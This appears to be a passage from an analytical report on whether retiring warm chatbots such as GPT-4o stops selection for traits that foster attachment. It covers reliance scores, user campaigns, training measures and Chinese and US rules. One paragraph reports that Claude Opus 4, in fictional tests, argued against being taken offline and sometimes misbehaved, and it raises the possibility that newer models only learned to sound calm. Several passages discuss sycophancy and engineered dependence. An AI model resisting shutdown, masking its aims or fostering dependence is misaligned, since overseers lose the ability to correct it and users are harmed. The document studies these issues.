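| December 2025 | Fixed conversations | GPT-5.1 Instant 0.945, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.938 |
| March 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.1 Instant 0.945, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.952, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.992 |
| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.3 Instant 0.987, GPT-5.5 Instant 0.965 (0.988 after a May update, 0.989 after a June update), GPT-5.6 Sol 0.961, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.965 |

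The fall in the score at GPT-5.1 is the most interesting change because this was the first of the two releases that OpenAI says GPT-4o's users shaped. The share of replies that broke the rules rose from 1.4% in October to 5.5%, still far below August's 31%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that early A/B tests with real users also pointed to a decline, though with low statistical confidence. A more conversational model may have been somewhat more likely to encourage dependence. But GPT-5.1 differed from its predecessor in many ways, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which of them lowered the score.

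Results for the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 show how uncertain these tests are. Its score on the fixed conversations fell slightly, from 0.812 to 0.785, while the A/B tests found an improvement with high confidence. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 0.955 for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, although the Instant version's score barely changed.

For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI switched to simulated users who respond to whatever the model writes (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, 2026). The model did better on emotional reliance than either predecessor, even though OpenAI had changed its tone in response to complaints. So user feedback can change a model's manner without making it more likely to foster dependence. However, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm and sexual content.

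OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the reasoning models in one comparable series, also with simulated users.

| Model | Emotional reliance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.915 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.953 |

Neither series rises or falls steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, describes GPT-5.6 Sol as largely comparable with the model it replaced in ChatGPT, despite a fall from 0.989 to 0.961. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance when it tested the new model with real users. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra then improved on GPT-5.6 Sol.

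User feedback may be pushing these models towards encouraging dependence, with OpenAI's training so far roughly cancelling the push, or there may be no such push. The scores cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because they measure only the combined result of everything OpenAI did.

OpenAI's voice models have done less well. GPT-4o's human-sounding voice was part of its original appeal. When OpenAI later compared its Advanced Voice Mode with the newer GPT-Live-1, the new model was much better at avoiding help with illicit behaviour (0.97, up from 0.74) and somewhat better on self-harm. But it was worse on emotional reliance, where the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 and the smaller version stayed at 0.78, so general safety improvements evidently don't always extend to emotional reliance.

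The test also misses much of what makes people attached. A person might bond with a model that responds kindly to bad news and asks about it the next day, and neither behavior breaks a rule. None of these cards gives an emotional reliance score for GPT-4o, so they cannot show how far its successors moved away from it.

The fixed conversations are usually very long, and their earlier turns contain undesirable replies from past models, so the test partly measures whether a new model will continue in an old model's manner. In ordinary use, OpenAI also reopens old GPT-4o chats in a later model. Models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns, as Meta's emoji experiment found, so a successor could pick up some of GPT-4o's affection from the chat itself, without any rating or retraining. The effect would be strongest for people with long histories. The score of 0.976 in October 2025 suggests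 that OpenAI can largely train a model to resist this, at least where the old replies broke OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be much less sycophantic, then within weeks worked on making it warmer. Together, the comparisons by Kirk and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann suggest a similar split across many companies' models, with a clear rise in relationship-seeking but no clear rise in sycophancy.

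### The campaigners' verdict

Wu found that 28% of the posts giving a reason to keep GPT-4o said that nothing could properly replace it. These posts complained that later models could not carry forward what users had valued in GPT-4o, or that they had particular faults of their own. Wu concludes that a company can replace a model technically without giving users an effective substitute.

Many of these posts were about OpenAI's restrictions as well as the new models' character. Among posts that objected to interference with a model's behaviour, such as switching models during sensitive conversations or tightening safety rules, 39% also said there was no equivalent alternative. Another user, quoted by Futurism (2026), complained that GPT-5.2 wasn't even "allowed to say 'I love you'" as GPT-4o had been. If that is accurate, the successor lacked expressions of affection because OpenAI had suppressed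 them, not because users had stopped rewarding them.

Wu's figures can't show how most users felt about the successors. Users who found GPT-5.1 warm enough had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o, so satisfied people gradually drop out of the sample. The average account in it posted almost ten times, which gives the most committed campaigners extra weight. Posting also peaked in February 2026, before GPT-5.3 Instant came out. The classification seems fairly sound for this category. In a sample of 200 posts, a human coder and the majority vote of five AI models agreed more on this category than on any other reason, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

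A broader group of users might judge a successor differently, as Conlon and Schwardmann's blind comparison of GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o suggests. A new model can suit most people better even if it lacks what a minority loved in the old one.

The campaign was still active in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and a month after the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to 量子位, one long-time supporter talked with GPT-4o over live video that month, using a version still available to developers. He praised how it followed his jokes and tone of voice, and wrote that understanding people in real time was worth more than benchmark scores. Two days later he published a proposal that OpenAI release the weights of retired models.

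A coalition had asked in July for the weights of a version from March 2025, apparently GG, which Altman had counted among the versions that were too sycophantic. Some of what campaigners miss is probably what OpenAI set out to remove, in which case their disappointment is a sign that the training worked. They may also want this version for other reasons, such as its humour or its skill at writing.

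Whether the complaints refute inheritance depends on the trait.

| Trait | What happened in OpenAI's later models |
|---|---|
| Warmth | Fell with GPT-5, then partly returned through updates and settings |
| Validation | Fell sharply with GPT-5; no comparable sycophancy scores for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.3 |
| Expressed affection | More restricted, according to at least one user |
| Memory | Old chats remained available, but a different model continued them |
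| Persona stability | Interrupted at every replacement |

Users who loved GPT-4o as an individual lost its whole combination of traits, so a Friendly setting understandably did not satisfy them. The argument about retirement holds if some traits that help people bond remain common in later models, even if no single model reproduces GPT-4o. Warmth is the best candidate for such a trait, while the evidence so far suggests that validation has become less common.

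The complaints also put pressure on later models. A user who finds a successor too cold may rate it lower, use it less or write to the company, and each of these favors a warmer version. The dissatisfaction would count against the argument if OpenAI had ignored it, but the company says it acted on the complaints about tone within months. It has not responded to those about the weights.

### Attachment to Claude Sonnet 4.5

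People have also become attached to models that OpenAI did not make. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people in relationships with chatbots, shared a petition against the retirement of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition*. The model had disappeared from some users' menus, but the forum discussion did not establish that Anthropic had set a shutdown date. One post described it as the closest replacement for models the writer had already lost, including GPT-4o, and one user wrote, "I haven't stopped grieving."

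IBTimes UK does not report the number of signatures, and a few posts on a specialised forum are weak evidence of how many Claude users feel this way. But the posts do show that an attachment can move from one company's model to another's. This matters because people who make the argument usually assume that a retired model's users stay with the company that retired it.

Anthropic does not hold OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so preference data carried over from GPT-4o cannot explain why these people found Claude a good substitute. Published text could have had some influence, since both companies train on internet text. Claude may also have developed similar traits independently. The preference model that Anthropic tested on replies from this version of Claude did not favour disempowering ones, so people can apparently bond with a model whose training did not clearly reward such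 behaviour.

GPT-4o's retirement could still affect later versions of Claude through the users who switched to it. Someone who learned to expect warmth from GPT-4o may reward it in Claude, and if they let Anthropic train on their chats, that preference enters Anthropic's training data. There is no evidence yet that enough people switched to have a measurable effect.

### Explaining a warmer successor

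At least four things could have made a successor such as GPT-5.1 warmer than the first version of GPT-5, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over from old records | A successor that is warm before its own users respond, perhaps with the old model's quirks | GPT-5 was cool at launch; OpenAI has not described the data behind GPT-5.1 in detail |
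| Renewed selection | A cool successor that warms as current users rate it | GPT-5 became warmer after complaints |
| A product decision | Stated plans and deliberate new features | OpenAI's January 2026 statement and the settings for warmth |
| Imitation of competitors | Similar changes at several companies that share no records | Rising relationship-seeking across many companies' models |

The product decision is the best documented, and OpenAI had made such decisions before. Its Model Behavior team had spent years changing ChatGPT's voice from a cautious robot's to a warm friend's, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so the company was aiming for warmth before anyone petitioned for GPT-4o. Not everyone at OpenAI valued the result. Wu quotes an employee who posted, six days before the date of GPT-5.1's system card, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

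However, a product decision is not fully separate from selection. OpenAI says that it changed GPT-5.1 because of what GPT-4o's users told it. If they had asked for a colder model, the company would presumably have decided differently. If so, users' preferences still shaped the next model through managers' decisions. The decision would be an alternative explanation to selection only if OpenAI would have made the model warmer regardless of what users wanted.

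GPT-5's cool tone at launch suggests that carry-over was not the main influence on that model, but it could still have had a weaker effect. Old ratings may have favoured warmth but been outweighed by OpenAI's new penalty for sycophancy. The system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 are little help. They use nearly the same sentence, which lists information that users "provide or generate" among the sources of training data, and it would be true whether OpenAI used millions of ratings of GPT-4o or none.

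Imitation is the hardest to trace because people also carry ideas between companies. 量子位 follows the career of Alexis Conneau, whom the head of OpenAI's Omni team credited with the original vision behind GPT-4o's voice. Conneau left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a company to build voice AI that understands and expresses emotion. Meta bought it in August 2025, and he has since worked on avatars that talk and change expression during video calls. A lifelike, emotional manner could reach Meta's products this way without any records from OpenAI's users. Competitors may also have influenced OpenAI. In his message, Turley blamed unprecedented competitive pressure, although the published parts do not say that rivals were winning with warmer models.

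The public evidence therefore shows that GPT-4o's users kept influencing OpenAI's work after the model was retired, as OpenAI says they shaped two later models. Their preferences did not pass on unchanged, however, since GPT-5 was much less sycophantic. The evidence cannot show how much of the later warmth came from stored ratings, new ratings or a manager's instructions. OpenAI could narrow this down by disclosing whether any reward model that scored GPT-5.1's replies was trained on ratings of GPT-4o. If none was, and the company also left GPT-4o's rated replies and chats out of the training data, the remaining explanations would be current users, deliberate design and competition.

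## What retirement does change, and which measures reach the traits

Retiring a warm model interrupts the process that shapes a company's later models, because the company stops collecting ratings of that model and users can no longer choose it over a cooler rival. How much this weakens selection for the traits that elicit attachment depends on what the company and its users do next, and some of what they do strengthens that selection again.

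### What retirement interrupts

Retirement stops new ratings from coming in, but that matters little if the company already has plenty. If a model is popular enough to set off a protest, the company has usually been collecting feedback on it for a long time.

The typical model lifecycle has shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12 months, according to an estimate cited in AI Central's newsletter article *Nothing Lasts Forever*. Shorter lifecycles give companies less time to collect feedback on each model. But a company that halves its models' time in service also chooses replacements twice as often, and if users' reactions count in every choice, faster retirement could strengthen selection for attachment-eliciting traits.

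Retirement also removes the warmest model from users' comparisons. Suppose three models have warmth levels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the gap between two replies' Bradley-Terry scores is 1.5 times the gap in their warmth. Users who compare the warmest model with the coolest choose the warmer reply 77% of the time. Once the company retires the warmest model, the widest remaining gap is between 0.5 and 0.1, and users choose the warmer reply 65% of the time. Their preference for warmth hasn't changed, but the company needs about 3.4 times as many comparisons to detect it with the same confidence. A small developer might miss the preference, but a service with hundreds of millions of users will still detect it. That service's remaining models also still write some replies that are warmer than others.

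For users, the most important change is the end of a bond with one persona. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese magazine report, follows people who lost AI companions on 15 July 2026, when at least two large platforms shut down the personas users had built. A restaurant owner messaged hers that she was on her way home and got a notice that it no longer existed. She decided not to rebuild it. Another woman paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories, and had her companion running in another app within days. The new version had no sense of time and no longer seemed to have a life of its own, but she was happy to have it.

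The restaurant owner's bond ended, and if she stays away from companion apps, her taste no longer influences any model. The other woman took her taste to a new company, which may now learn from it. The report gives no figures on how many people did either.

A retirement is also limited evidence of how much protest a company will put up with. OpenAI gave way within 24 hours in August 2025 but held firm in February 2026, so it evidently became more willing to put up with protest. By February, however, it had made the replacements friendlier, which made holding firm easier. Putting up with protest over one model is also easier than selling a less friendly product, because a less friendly manner can keep driving users away after a protest would have faded.

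Retirement can add to the pressure, because it prompts people to ask for the old model's manner back. After the Chinese shutdowns, users boycotted the platforms' official method of moving their characters, gave the replacement products bad ratings and filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer sites. Much of this feedback is a poor guide to taste, because a one-star rating meant to punish a company doesn't reflect how its new app writes. A company that trained on such ratings might still end up penalizing anything unlike the old model. It could reduce this risk by leaving feedback from the first weeks after a retirement out of its training data.

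### Whether attachment keeps models in service longer

Attachment may delay a model's retirement. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that attached users make a model harder to withdraw, so companies may keep old models running longer than is technically sensible. Naito draws on research into brand loyalty and on 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-5's launch. About 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. People who post about a removal are mostly those it upset, so these percentages don't show how common attachment was among users. Naito infers the effect on service life rather than measuring it.

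GPT-4o fits the argument, since protests kept it in ChatGPT for about 190 more days. Those days probably added little to OpenAI's preference data. If 0.1% of users chose the model each day, the extension produced as much use as 0.19 days as the default model, which it had already been for 451 days. Even if each remaining user rated replies 50 times as often as other users, the extension would be worth only 9.5 days, about 2% of the earlier total. The share of users was probably higher at first, but an average of 1% would not change the conclusion much.

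Keeping the old model available longer could even reduce selection for attachment-eliciting traits in its successor, because attached users who stay with the old model don't rate the new one. Suppose attached users prefer warm replies to cool ones 75% of the time, the successor's other users are evenly split, and attached users would supply 7% of the successor's ratings if they moved to it. Retiring the old model would then raise the share of choices for warmth from 50% to almost 52%. This protection disappears if the company pools ratings from both models.

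Naito's argument also applies to changes in a model's behaviour. Attached users may resist an update that makes their model less affectionate, as they resist its removal, and a company may then hesitate to train against the trait. That hesitation could affect later models more than keeping the old model in service for a few extra months. Naito therefore recommends measuring attachment before it becomes widespread, and suggests announcing schedules and keeping the old and new models available together for a short period.

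Such an overlap is kinder to users, but it also gives the company unusually clear evidence of which manner they prefer, because they can switch between a warm old model and a cooler new one. That evidence can make the successor warmer only if someone trains on it.

### Whether retirement harms the alignment of later models

In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) makes a different argument, that retirement itself damages later models. The essay presents evidence that many models, especially older Claude models, react to the prospect of retirement with strong aversion, and that newer ones do so much less. Starlight suggests that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer, that this has harmed their thinking and emotions, and that it is bad for alignment, meaning how reliably models act as people intend. Starlight wrote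 the essay on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group, but describes it as unfinished, and the group's founders had not reviewed it.

If this is right, retirement passes on something that users never rewarded. One way this could happen is that people publish accounts of how a company treated an old model, and a later model learns from them. Keeping old models available might then help, but a company could stop training on user ratings without solving the problem. For attachment-eliciting traits, ending that training might help, while a company could keep old models available and still have the problem.

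Training may be a simpler explanation for the decline in aversion. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, and sometimes misbehaved when the test left it no ethical way to prevent this. Anthropic regards such behaviour as partly a matter for training. Newer models may be calmer because that training worked, or they may have learned only to sound calm. Support for Starlight's explanation would require evidence that the calmer models do worse in other respects than similar models without the same training.

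Anima Labs' founders, Tessera and Janus (2025), make a broader case in *On Deprecations* that doesn't depend on this evidence. They argue that companies should avoid retiring models while nobody knows whether models have moral status or which approach to alignment will work, because retirement is at least partly irreversible. Preserving the weights partly answers this objection, since a company can later put an archived model back into service.

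Exceptions to retirement could, however, affect the traits that elicit attachment. If companies regularly spared their best-loved models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 3, retirement would select for the traits that make people love a model. One exception is too few to have much effect.

### Measures that act on data and objectives

A company that wants to weaken selection on these traits has to change what it collects, what it rewards or what it releases.

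| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight on user reactions | The route from ratings through reward models | A/B tests, annotators' tastes, design goals |
| Longer-term satisfaction measures | Rewards for replies that please only briefly | Attachment that keeps people satisfied |
| No training on emotional conversations | Feedback from the chats where bonds are likeliest to form | Feedback from other chats, A/B tests that count every user |
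| Tests that can block a release | Versions above a set limit | Increases below the limit, traits nobody tests |
| Written rules against fostering reliance | Replies that graders recognise as violations | Warmth and other permitted conduct |

Lowering the weight on user reactions is the most direct of these measures. If a chat model starts with 20% warm replies and the bonus for warmth would raise this to 65%, halving the weight would keep the share from rising above 40%, and removing the reward would leave it at 20%. Removing the reward would not reduce any warmth the model had already inherited from its predecessors, so the company would have to train against that separately.

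Longer-term measures could detect effects that thumbs-up ratings don't show. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's enjoyment of relationship-seeking models faded over a month while their sadness at parting grew. Asking users after a month whether they were glad of the time they had spent might give a different result from counting return visits. But fewer people would reply, and those content to depend on a chatbot would still rate it highly. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would also often have to decide before the results came in.

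A company can exclude only the emotional conversations it identifies. Suppose 20,000 of a million ratings come from emotional conversations, and attached users supply 7.5% of those. A filter that catches nine in ten leaves 2,000 of these ratings. If it misses everyone's conversations at the same rate, attached users still supply 7.5% of what is left. The reward model has less evidence about what people want when they are upset, but that evidence favors the same responses. With a perfect filter, it would have no such evidence, and its scores for a lonely user's conversation would depend on what it had learned from other conversations, such as requests for recipes or code.

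Tests that can block a launch, like those OpenAI promised in 2025, can reduce a trait if the company tightens the limit with each release. To do so, it needs to keep the test the same or rerun it on old models after every revision.

Companies have also written down how their models should treat people who come to rely on them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, rules out sycophancy and tells the assistant to support users' ties to other people, even if a user sees the assistant as a companion. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent for Claude, says the model should not flatter people or try to increase reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It allows Claude to give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it.

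These documents influence a model when the company trains it on examples that follow them, or has graders score its replies against them. A grader can mark down a reply that discourages someone from seeing friends, even if users liked it. But people can also come to rely on the model over months of kind replies that are each unobjectionable, and a grader who sees only one conversation can't tell what the person would endorse on reflection.

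### China's rules on human-like services

China has made some of these aims legally binding. Five government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The table summarises the articles most relevant to selection, based on a full translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

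| Article | Requirement | Where it could act |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No excessive catering to users that induces dependence and damages their real relationships | The model's conduct |
| 10 | No service goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence | Training and release targets |
| 16 | No training on sensitive personal information from users' interactions without separate consent | Preference data and saved conversations |
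| 19 | Prompt end to the service when the user asks to leave | Replies that press people to stay |
| 22–23 | Safety assessments, including before launch and at set numbers of users | The decision to release |

In the Japanese translation, the ban in Article 8 covers catering that induces dependence *and* harms the user's relationships with other people. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) gives the Chinese wording, which also ends with the damage to real relationships. If regulators read it this way, a chatbot that flatters people and makes them dependent breaks this rule only when their other relationships suffer, so the ban would target a harm that can follow from attachment rather than attachment itself.

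Article 10 deals with objectives, which is where selection on a trait begins, but it prohibits dependence only as a goal. A company that trains its model to increase return visits can say, and may believe, that it is aiming for usefulness, even though the training can favour replies that make people dependent. The article would be much stronger if regulators treated a predictable result of the training target as part of the goal.

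Article 16's limit on training data applies only to sensitive personal information, which in Chinese law includes health, religious belief, finances and anything about children under 14. A conversation about depression would probably qualify, but one about missing an old friend might not. Companies can also ask for consent, and the users who trust a companion most may be the most likely to agree. Their preferences would then make up a larger share of the remaining data.

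Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), says companies must ask for this permission separately and prominently, and can't include it only in general terms. He also says the parameters of a lawfully trained model do not simply belong to any one user. The rules let people delete their chat histories, but on this view they still have no clear claim on a model already trained on those chats.

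Services have to submit a safety assessment before launch, after major technical changes, and once they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the company handles training data and how long people use the service. Long use may be a sign of dependence, but the required topics don't include a measure of dependence itself. A company could therefore file a complete assessment without testing whether its new model is easier to bond with than the previous one.

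General assistants may escape the rules, which exempt customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* argues that a so-called work assistant could still be covered if it remembers employees' moods and keeps up a relationship with them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the rules are unlikely to reach providers outside China. Kirk and colleagues found that people in Britain who used AI for companionship mostly turned to general-purpose assistants. If Chinese users do the same, much of the selection for attachment-eliciting traits could happen in products that may not be covered.

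董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also find it unclear whom the rules regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. A companion app may run on another company's model, and that company may have trained the model to show the warmth that the app sells. Rules that bind only the app would not reach the source of the trait.

Fines reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. These are small sums for a large company, but regulators can also shut a service down.

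Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by 郭, expects the rules to push companies away from making their products as sticky as possible, but it is too early to tell whether he is right. The first visible effect was a wave of retirements. The two platforms that closed their user-built characters did so on the day the rules took effect, and other companies moved theirs to separate apps. Rules partly aimed at how companion chatbots behave thus led companies to withdraw them, and some users took their attachments elsewhere. The rules also require companies to warn users before ending a service, which may soften the loss but doesn't affect what the next model is like.

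### US companion laws and deletion orders

American laws on companion chatbots regulate how companies train the chatbots much less than the Chinese rules do. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares New York's and California's laws with a draft of the Chinese rules. In the American approach, users decide what kind of relationship they want, and the law is meant only to prevent extremes such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and expects designers to build in certain values.

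New York requires companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, has similar requirements. According to Mondaq, it also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break and, from July 2027, to report each year on their precautions against self-harm. A reminder may interrupt a long conversation, but neither law restricts using ratings in training or choosing a version because people return to it more. An early draft of SB 243 came closer, since it would have restricted features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that part.

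In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from them and use people's conversations. Such an inquiry could reveal which users' reactions trained which models, but only if the agency asks in that much detail and publishes what it learns.

Besides imposing fines, the FTC can order a company to delete data and the models built from it. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete photos kept after users closed their accounts, along with the facial recognition models built from users' pictures. The agency later used the same remedy against WW International.

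For a chatbot, which models such an order covers would depend on its wording. Suppose a company trains a reward model on unlawfully obtained conversations, uses it to train a chat model, and then trains a successor on some of that chat model's replies. An order that names only models trained directly on the conversations would cover the reward model but might miss both chat models. A wider order would cover all three, but the company could lose an expensive product, so a court or regulator would want good evidence linking the chat models to the conversations.

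Orders of this kind depend on how a company obtained or kept its data. If users agreed to the training, a regulator would need some other legal ground, even if the data strongly favoured dependence. Even the widest order only stops the traits from carrying over through old data, and current users' preferences could still select for them again.

In a case closer to companionship, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won in 2021 and told it to correct its practices, according to Mondaq. The company had trained a companion chatbot on private KakaoTalk messages from users of another of its apps, without getting their consent for the new purpose. Data collected through one product had shaped the manner of another, which the people who wrote the messages had never used.

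### The case for letting users choose

All these measures assume that selection on attachment-eliciting traits needs restraining, which many users and some researchers would dispute. People say they want a warm assistant, and companies are supposed to make what people want. Several studies reviewed by De Freitas found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness for a while, in one case about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped keep them from suicide. The Replika result relies on users' own reports and has no comparison group, but these findings are reason enough not to treat every bond with a chatbot as harmful.

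De Freitas argues that society should try to prevent dysfunctional attachment and engineered dependence rather than attachment itself. Designers could keep a companion's empathy and constant availability while removing its guilt-inducing goodbyes and displays of distress. They should also avoid abrupt updates, which make the companion unreliable. By this standard, a badly handled retirement is also a harm.

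Cui Jingzi reaches a similar position from Chinese law in the 法治日报 commentary *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026). Cui accepts that human-like services can meet legitimate emotional needs, but rejects manipulation. Cui argues that users should know what they are dealing with, be able to leave without emotional pressure, and have separate controls for the features that most affect the strength of the bond.

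The harm may be hard to separate fully from the warmth, since training for warmth can also make a model less accurate. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggested that using a warm model strengthens the wish for one. If so, the wish is weaker evidence that the product is good for people, though the same could be said of novels or friendship.

One person's rating can also change the default manner a company's model uses with other people, as in Meta's heart experiment. This is a problem because people have a right to choose a warm companion for themselves, but not for everyone else.

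Individual settings, like ChatGPT's for warmth, avoid this problem. Someone who wants affection can turn warmth up, and the default can stay cooler for everyone else. But records of how many people turn it up are also evidence of what users like, and a company could use them to decide how warm to make the next default. To keep the choice individual, the company would have to exclude those records, and ratings given under a warm setting, from decisions that affect everyone.
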